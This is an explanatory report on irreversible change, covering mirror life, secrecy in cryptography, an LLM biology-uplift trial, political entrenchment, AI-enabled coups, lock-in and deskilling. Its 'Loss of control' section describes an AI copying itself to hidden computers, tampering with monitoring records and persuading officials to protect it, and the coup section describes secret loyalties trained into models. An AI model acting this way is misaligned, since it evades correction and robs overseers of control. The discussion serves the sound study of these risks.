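In all these cases the scientists already had their results, whereas with mirror life, scientists are trying to stop before anyone has any. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but nature almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics work by fitting the usual forms, so they might fail to recognise it.

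In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged colleagues not to create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the possible results as catastrophic, including "irreversible ecological disruption". Medicines for people would be very hard to develop and distribute in time, and protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible.

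Some of the signatories had once hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The signatories now believe that nobody is pursuing this goal. A German government committee on biological safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Several American funders said they would not pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none existed as of February 2026. Wellcome, one of the largest medical charities, requires researchers to manage the risks of mirror life but does not rule the research out (*Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*).

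The firmest step came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for experiments that could make a germ significantly more dangerous to society. The ban expressly includes creating mirror organisms, and it also covers attempts to bring back eradicated or extinct germs. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit government-wide prohibition of its kind. But the policy has large gaps. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow it, so it would not have stopped a Canadian team with commercial funding from making horsepox. It also generally permits research done purely on computers, including the design of new germs.

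Scientists still disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin said that the evidence for their escaping the immune system was weak and that several common antibiotics should work on them. Participants in a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), thought much of the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. They also disagreed about where research should stop. Some would forbid making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, while others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, who studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because a small breach would then put the world at risk.

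The restraint has held so far, but biologists have given up little by it, since chemists can make medically useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Unlike the physicists of 1939, biologists also have no wartime enemy to beat. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND estimate that the creation of mirror life is still ten to thirty years away. Restraint will be harder to maintain if mirror life becomes easier to create or somebody finds a profitable use for it.

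### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has made public, but only the recipient has the key that decrypts it. Online banking and shopping came to depend on the idea.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were the first to develop public-key cryptography. According to an account on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, James Ellis described the idea in an internal report in 1970, Clifford Cocks added a practical method in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson added a different one in 1974. GCHQ told the public nothing until December 1997, long after the secret had lost its value because others had made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Americans who knew nothing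 of the British work, published the idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ had been ahead by six years on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie later accepted the British claim.

The British had kept control of every document, but they couldn't stop other clever people from thinking about the same problem. They also missed much of what their discovery could do. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, never occurred to them, because they were thinking about military uses rather than commercial ones.

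Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. Designers at the computer company IBM discovered it in 1974 and kept quiet after discussing it with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Two Israeli academics published the same technique around 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that IBM had discovered it earlier and kept it secret.

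### American controls on cryptography

The NSA worried about open research on cryptography from the start. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Steven Levy tells the story in *Crypto* (2001). Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman could defend himself but worried about his students, so he presented their papers for them at a conference that October. In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, then withdrew both after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials settled on a voluntary system for researchers to send papers to the NSA before publication. Physicists had accepted something similar in 1940 because they feared a German bomb, but many cryptographers thought that publishing made everyone safer, since a code that experts have tried and failed to break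 deserves more trust.

By the 1990s the US government had turned to controlling encryption products. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but they generally needed a licence to export it and could easily export only weakened versions. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon appeared on computers abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules covered software on a disk but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

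Export controls on encryption could not recall the knowledge, but they did slow its use, because companies found it simpler to sell one product with weak encryption everywhere. They also left many websites vulnerable. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls had stopped requiring export-grade encryption, researchers showed that an attacker could make these sites fall back on it and then break it.

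In March 2026, Google researchers reported a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the encryption that protects many cryptocurrencies. Users of those currencies needed to know how soon to change their systems, but the full design might help an attacker. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave estimates of the resources needed but withheld the design. The team also supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which let outsiders verify mathematically that it had a working design of the stated size without seeing the design.

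Craig Gidney, a member of the team, wrote that they had not expected the secret to last the year. He observed that keeping one secret requires keeping others. On 2 June, PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that other people had matched and improved on the hidden design within two months. The proof may even have encouraged them by removing any doubt that such a design existed. The loss did little immediate damage because nobody had a quantum computer large enough to use the design.

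### Is written knowledge enough?

A cipher works for anyone who copies it correctly, but a biological method may not. Drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists, Kathleen Vogel in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) found that people who had instructions could still be very far from producing a working weapon. When the Soviet Union opened a new plant in Kazakhstan to produce a weapon it already had, the staff received written procedures and were joined by experienced colleagues from elsewhere in the programme, but they still needed several years to make the process work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

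Much of the difficulty lay in acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical skill that the builders of nuclear bombs also needed time to develop. Ouagrham-Gormley considers organisation equally important. Weapons programmes divide work among isolated teams to prevent leaks, and this secrecy can slow them down because people who could have solved one another's problems never meet.

This evidence comes mostly from programmes that ended in the 1990s, before online video and long before AI models that could answer a beginner's questions.

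Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers'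 industry body, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The secondary results were a little better for AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, this difference in success rates was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success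 at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

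Some of the trial's evidence counts against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. More than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that people are supposed to learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video can apparently convey some of what text cannot. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended most on analysing genetic sequences, and many beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Two in five people in the group with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

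The models in the study dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and developers have released several stronger generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It is good evidence that models with high scores on written biology tests did not turn beginners into virologists in the summer of 2025, but poor evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

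### The record, and what is missing from it

| Episode | When people tried restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Before publication, by consultation only | Published |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | Before publication, by review only | Published; sequence still public |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Before publication | Published after about half a year |
| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | Before publication | Secret for about 14 months; existing antitoxin worked |
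| Horsepox, 2018 | Before publication | Two journals refused; a third published |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Before discovery | Nobody known to be trying; no global ban |
| British public-key methods, 1970–74 | Before publication | Others found them within two to six years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Before publication | Others found it after about 16 years |
| US pressure on cryptographers, from 1977 | Before publication | Open research continued |
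| US encryption export controls, 1990s | After publication | Slowed use; mostly abandoned in 2000 |
| Google's quantum design, 2026 | Before publication | Others matched it within about two months |

Nobody can calculate how often containment works, because a secret that has held completely is unknown to outsiders and cannot appear in the table. There may be a handful of such secrets or hundreds, so the failures listed here don't show that secrets nearly always come out. Historians learned of GCHQ's discovery only because GCHQ chose to reveal it, and Schneier noted that outsiders still did not know whether the NSA had found public-key cryptography even earlier. Similarly, a biologist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and never mentions it leaves no record.

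By contrast, if a government had successfully recalled a method that thousands of people had already read, at least some of them would probably remember that it had once been public. No episode in the table ended in a successful recall.

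## Political irreversibility: power that cannot be taken back

Power is hard to take back because the few people who hold it can use it to stop everyone else from removing them. This differs from a leaked method, which nobody can recall because too many people have it.

### How arrangements resist reversal

An arrangement can become hard to reverse without anyone intending it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) modelled how this happens. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns.

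Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer gets 10 from the one they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every existing user of the one they choose. While the two are roughly level, all buyers follow their own taste. Once A happens to lead by more than 20 users, even people who prefer B do better with A, so A gains every new buyer. Persuading the next buyer who prefers B to choose it would take a subsidy of just over 8 when A leads by 100, and just over 98 when A leads by 1,000. The winner depends on which buyers happened to arrive first, and it may be the worse technology.

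The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to path dependence, in which early steps become hard to reverse. Laws apply to everyone, so a dissatisfied citizen can't simply choose different ones the way a customer can choose another product, and changing them takes many people acting together. Bad arrangements can also survive for a long time because people struggle to tell which policy caused which result. A group that wins authority can use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, which makes it more likely to win again.

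Some rules are hard to change by design. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block one. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) argues that politicians can get much the same result without such a rule by changing who has political power. A party can protect its laws from repeal by keeping its opponents from winning elections, either by taking the vote away from their supporters or by weakening the organisations that pay for their campaigns. Paul Starr's *Entrenchment* (2019) includes American slavery as a case. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, who could not vote. It took a civil war to abolish slavery.

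Opposition parties sometimes contribute to their own loss of power. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, describe how Venezuela's opposition parties boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which allowed Hugo Chávez's party to take complete control of the legislature, the Supreme Court and other institutions. Ten years later the opposition united and won a large majority in the legislature, but the court blocked most of what the new majority tried to do.

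Entrenchment can also outlast the government that set it up. After Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it filled the Constitutional Tribunal, the country's highest constitutional court, with loyalists. The party lost power in 2023, but *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that the Tribunal obstructed the new government's efforts to free the public media from party control. When the government tried to reform the Tribunal itself, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, used his powers against the bills. A government in this position must either remove the loyalists lawfully, which gives them years to obstruct it, or break the law to remove them faster, which damages the rule of law it promised to restore.

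### Entrenchment that protects people

Entrenchment can also protect people. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity. But the US Constitution used the same device to protect the slave trade by ruling out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban it. How hard an arrangement is to change is therefore weak evidence of whether it is harmful.

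A more useful test is to ask what people can still do once the arrangement is in place. An entrenched right to criticise the government takes an option away from rulers but leaves the public able to remove them. A ban on opposition parties takes away the means by which people might have reversed the ban or anything else the government does. This test leaves some hard cases. A permanent constitutional cap on taxes, for example, would leave elections intact but bind people who never agreed to it.

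People also cannot always tell what they are being offered. In 2010 the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most strengthened civil liberties and social rights, but Somer and McCoy explain that several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others warned that the damage might be irreversible. The package passed, and Turkish democracy has eroded a great deal since.

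Somer and McCoy contrast this with Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, which seemed more momentous but posed no imminent threat to democracy. Leaving may be very expensive to undo, but the vote was not politically irreversible in the sense used here, because Britons who regret it can still elect a government that will apply to rejoin.

### The argument that AI changes this

Two works set out most of the case that AI could make power far harder to take back. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, ask how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask how long a regime built on AI could last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Put together, the argument has five premises:

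1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and have often fallen when those people refused.
2. AI could do enough of the work that refusal would no longer threaten a ruler.
3. The AI systems would stay loyal to whoever controlled them.
4. AI systems could preserve the regime's aims after its founders died.
5. No outside power would be able to overthrow it.

Plenty of evidence shows that rulers need cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to seize power had tanks on the streets of Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and a firing squad shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu three days later. Refusal does not always work. Earlier in 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

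Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass undetected into the systems that the army and ministries buy. Or a small group could have exclusive use of the most capable models, giving it the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, weapons designers and hackers that nobody else could match.

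AI could probably replace a censor or an intelligence analyst sooner than a soldier, because a soldier's work is physical. But a ruler does not have to replace everyone. If 10,000 people with good AI systems could do what once took 500,000, the ruler could pick the 10,000 most loyal and pay them extremely well.

It is much less certain that the AI would stay loyal. Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they want, and a dictator might do no better. A disloyal AI would not necessarily help the dictator's subjects. One commenter on the coup analysis argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A failed attempt at a human dictatorship might therefore leave the AI in charge.

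The claim about preserving aims starts from the fact that rulers die, which often changes what a regime does even if the regime survives. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco's death. Stalin's successors emptied most of his labour camps, and Mao's reversed his economic policies, though the Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. A ruler's death isn't a reliable remedy, since the Kim family has twice passed power in North Korea from father to son.

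Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove this source of change. An AI system's aims are information, so computers can store many copies of them, compare the copies and correct any errors. Before a new system took over a job in the regime, existing systems could test whether it shared the original aims. If a situation arose that the founders had not foreseen, the regime could consult a copy of an AI system that understood their wishes, or even a detailed simulation of a founder's mind, instead of relying on successors to interpret those wishes as courts interpret an old constitution. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is technically feasible, but don't say that it is likely. The aims need not be tyrannical, since a group of democracies could entrench the rights of minorities in the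 same way.

Earlier support for the idea was much thinner. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had argued that this might be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The later report supplies much of the missing detail, but its hardest claim remains untested. We know how to store an aim perfectly, but not how to apply it well for a thousand years. A regime told to "protect the nation" would have to decide what counts as the nation after centuries of migration and technical change, and identical copies might all make the same disastrous mistake.

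The regime would also have to survive its rivals. Foreign armies removed the Nazis in 1945 and both Idi Amin and the Khmer Rouge in 1979. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that freer countries also undermine dictatorships by example, because subjects and even officials can see that people live better elsewhere. A world government would have no such neighbours. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the lasting institution. As long as several countries have comparable AI, a permanent worldwide regime seems much less likely. But rivals abroad may not free people from a regime that rules only one country. North Korea's far richer neighbours have left its rulers in place because a war would be too destructive.

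The argument that a regime could last fifty years needs only some of these premises. The regime would have to control enough AI to survive refusals and deter invasion, but it would not need perfect error correction or a world without rivals. The argument that it could last millions of years needs all five premises, so it is weaker. For most people living under it, a regime that lasted fifty years would be practically irreversible.

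The extreme case is Toby Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form. Ord divides such worlds by who wants them. A small group might impose one on everyone else, as could happen after an AI-enabled coup. Most people might choose one because they believed in a mistaken ideology. Or nobody might want one, but competition might prevent anyone from changing course. A developer that tested its models only for their usefulness in a coup would miss the second and third possibilities.

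### How often countries have recovered

History gives some reason to doubt that any hold on power is permanent. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used democracy ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, to look for every case since 1900 of autocratization, a substantial and sustained loss of a country's democratic qualities. They then counted how many soon reversed.

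A decline in a country's democracy score counts as reversed if the score then rises substantially, the rise begins within five years of the end of the decline, and the two are linked. In Zambia, for example, the government began restricting free speech and assembly under President Michael Sata, and the decline continued under Edgar Lungu. Opponents organised quietly in response to the repression, and Lungu, who had looked secure, lost the 2021 election. The version published in 2025 calls such a reversal a U-turn and finds 102 of them among 198 episodes of decline up to 2023. Nine in ten of the U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

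Other researchers have counted differently and found much less to celebrate.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All episodes of autocratization, 1900–2023, that made a U-turn (Nord and colleagues) | 52% |
| The same, last 30 years only (Nord and colleagues) | 73% |
| Episodes starting in democracies, 1900–2023, in which democracy broke down and then returned (V-Dem) | 46% |
| The same, last 30 years only (V-Dem) | 42% |
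| Returns to democracy since 1994 that lasted five years (Bianchi and colleagues) | about 10% |
| Countries with democratic backsliding since 1990 that have regained their original level (Somer and McCoy) | 4 of 25 |

The highest figures partly reflect how a U-turn is defined. The country must improve substantially after the decline, but it does not have to become a democracy or regain everything it lost. Bianchi and colleagues note that of the 68 episodes between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to roughly its old level, 36 began and ended in a non-democracy. They also find that recoveries have become more fragile. Before 1994, 82 per cent of returns to democracy lasted at least five years. Since then, only those in Mali and Malawi have lasted that long, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

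Somer and McCoy look at a narrower problem, the gradual erosion of democracy by elected governments. They count only Sri Lanka as having sustained a full recovery for more than five years. Yet Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka to show how hard recovery is. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but found the institutions he wanted to reform full of people loyal to his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa. In 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to give Rajapaksa the job. Whether a country counts as a success depends a lot on which years the researcher examines.

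The five-year limit also makes reversals look rarer than they are. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in a coup in 1981, and the country began to democratise in 1992. Nord and colleagues do not count this as a U-turn because too much had changed by then for the recovery to be a reaction to the coup. Chile's return to democracy after Augusto Pinochet also came too late to count. So the 48 per cent of episodes without a U-turn include many that people eventually reversed. Even the fragile recoveries are evidence against permanence, because in countries with unstable governments, authoritarian ones fall too.

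These cases cannot settle whether AI would make power permanent, because all these rulers depended on human cooperation. Suppose that 52 of 100 would-be autocrats lose power, and that in 40 of those cases (an invented figure) the decisive cause is that soldiers, officials or election staff refuse an order. If AI let autocrats survive such refusals, only 12 would lose power, and the historical rate would be a very poor guide. An election defeat would belong among the 40 if the president wanted to stay but could not find enough people to falsify the count and enforce the result. The record also includes the Netherlands between 1940 and 1949, where the reversal depended on foreign armies, so that case would not carry over to a regime that no army could defeat.

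But given this record, anyone who predicts permanent power has to say which causes of past reversals AI would remove, and give some evidence that it can remove them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence so far comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest. They matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of news events, to government purchasing records. The records included about 28,000 contracts between AI companies and police or other security agencies. Under one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system meant to cover at least 30 million people.

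Unrest led local police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Testing whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police do not control. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers could therefore test whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

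An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that the quieter places were simply richer or better run. However, in two of the four versions of the analysis, the main result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually require.

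The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology. Within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. This is a form of increasing returns, because unrest leads to purchases that improve the software, which makes the next protest easier to prevent.

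Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Only about a quarter of the events they counted were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Reducing local unrest under a strong government is also very different from saving a weak one that its own officials have begun to desert. On cooperation, they found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. That is a small change in the direction the coup argument predicts, but officers still had to make the arrests. The software could recognise faces but could not plan an operation or give orders. The results are decent evidence that AI can weaken one of the checks on a government, but little evidence about whether it could remove them all.

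### Loss of control

If an AI system held power against the wishes of the people it affected, it could in theory hand control back, but they could no longer force it to. It might have copied itself to computers they could not find, tampered with the records they used to monitor it, or persuaded some officials to protect it. An AI pursuing almost any aim would have a reason to prevent people from interfering, even if it hated no one.

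An AI dictator would face some of the same obstacles as a human one. Until machines can maintain power stations and build computer chips, an AI needs people to do that work, and they might refuse. But an AI would not age, so it would have no succession problem. It also might not need living subjects, as a human dictator does, so its rule could more easily lead from political to physical irreversibility.

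Davidson and colleagues treat coups and AI takeover as similar threats, and some of the same safeguards would help against both. An audit that looks for secret loyalties to a company's chief executive might also find aims that nobody intended. Other safeguards reduce one threat but increase the other. A model that always obeys its operator is less likely to escape human control, but it would also be ideal for an operator planning a coup. A model that refuses illegal orders would be much less useful to the plotters, but it has to judge for itself what is illegal, so people have to accept that it will sometimes refuse legal orders by mistake.

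Some losses of control would be brief. For example, a model might copy itself to an outside server, and engineers might delete every copy within hours. A loss of control becomes politically irreversible only when nobody can regain control with the money, knowledge and time they have. This could happen even with an AI that never resisted people, if they came to rely on it too heavily to switch it off.

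## Dependence: AI that could be switched off but is too costly to give up

Dependence means relying on a system so heavily that withdrawing it would cause serious harm. It can preserve a bad arrangement for as long as entrenchment can, even if nobody defends the arrangement. Poland's new government struggled to reform the Constitutional Tribunal because allies of the old government obstructed the reforms. By contrast, a hospital may keep a faulty AI system that everyone involved, even the supplier, wants gone, because patients would suffer while the staff learned to manage without it.

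An arrangement can involve both entrenchment and dependence, for example if the supplier of an AI that reads scans also lobbies against a law that would make hospitals keep a backup. The two problems need different remedies, because defeating the lobbyists does not help a hospital that has no staff left who can read a scan.

### Skills, contracts and institutions

People who stop doing a task usually get worse at it, and beginners may never learn it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of robotic surgery, which let the expert surgeon control the operation from a console and left trainees with less to do. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, reports a distinction between deskilling, the loss of a skill someone had, and "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it. A surgeon who is out of practice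 may recover quickly, but one who never learned needs full training from somebody who did. A profession can therefore lose a skill when its experienced members retire, as the makers of Fogbank did, even if none of its members has forgotten anything.

Changing suppliers can also be expensive. According to Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a public service that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its security and monitoring services, rebuild any models it has adapted and retrain its staff. A government can have full legal authority over the service and still have no practical way to move it without interrupting it. Tran asks whether an alternative remains technically, contractually and organisationally feasible, which is a stricter test than whether the contract has a cancellation clause.

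Institutions also change around an AI system. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide claims in a minute. The office closes its local branches and promises same-day decisions, and the legislature starts writing rules too detailed for any official to apply by hand. Rehiring the old staff would not be enough to replace the AI, because they never had to decide claims that quickly or under such detailed rules.

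### Collingridge's dilemma

These costs build up while people are still finding out whether a technology does harm. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming." Early on, a government could control the technology but doesn't know enough to justify doing so, and by the time it does, other technologies and habits have adjusted to this one. Collingridge called that adjustment entrenchment, using the word more broadly than it is used here.

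He recommended decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, which means keeping alternatives available even when the favoured technology looks better. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The dilemma is a tendency that societies have sometimes escaped. Governments managed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals decades after refrigerators and aerosols began to rely on them, largely because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Whether AI becomes hard to give up also depends on what could replace it.

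### A firm with two thresholds

A firm may need a much stronger reason to abandon AI than it needed to adopt it. In an example with invented figures, an insurance firm employs ten claims experts, who together cost £1 million a year. Replacing them with AI would cost £500,000 in redundancy pay and new software, or £100,000 a year over five years. The firm therefore adopts AI only if running it costs £900,000 a year or less, which is at least 10 per cent less than the experts cost.

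To switch back from AI once its experts have gone, the firm would have to recruit and train new ones, and it would lose business while they learned. That would cost £3 million, or £600,000 a year over five years. Employing the experts would cost another £1 million a year, so the firm will switch back only if AI costs more than £1.6 million a year, 60 per cent more than employing the experts.

| Yearly cost of AI | Firm that still has its experts | Firm that has dismissed them |
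|---|---|---|
| £850,000 | Adopts AI | Keeps AI |
| £1.2 million | Keeps its experts | Keeps AI |
| £1.7 million | Keeps its experts | Rehires experts |

At a price of £1.2 million, two otherwise identical firms make opposite choices because of what they did earlier. The supplier can exploit this by attracting a firm at £850,000 and then raising the price to nearly £1.6 million.

Harm affects the firm's decision in the same way as price. Suppose the firm adopts AI at £850,000 and then discovers that the system's mistakes cost it another £500,000 a year. The total of £1.35 million would have stopped it from adopting AI, but is too low to make it go back. If customers bear the cost of the mistakes, the firm has even less reason to go back.

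The firm could protect itself by keeping two of its experts for £200,000 a year. But that would raise its total costs to £1.05 million, more than it paid before AI, and a competitor that kept no experts could undercut it. If every insurer decides against keeping experts for this reason, there will eventually be few left to hire, and the cost of going back will rise for the whole industry.

### Doctors' detection rates after working with AI

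The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from days without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

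Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise two further objections: the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found, the kind that matter most, did not fall.

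Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the old unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill. But a heavier workload would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails, and recommended regular practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, so if the loss was real, ordinary work without AI did not prevent it. The Polish team replied that its study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

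### Whether the skill comes back

A temporary loss of skill would make AI much easier to give up than a lasting one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

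| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

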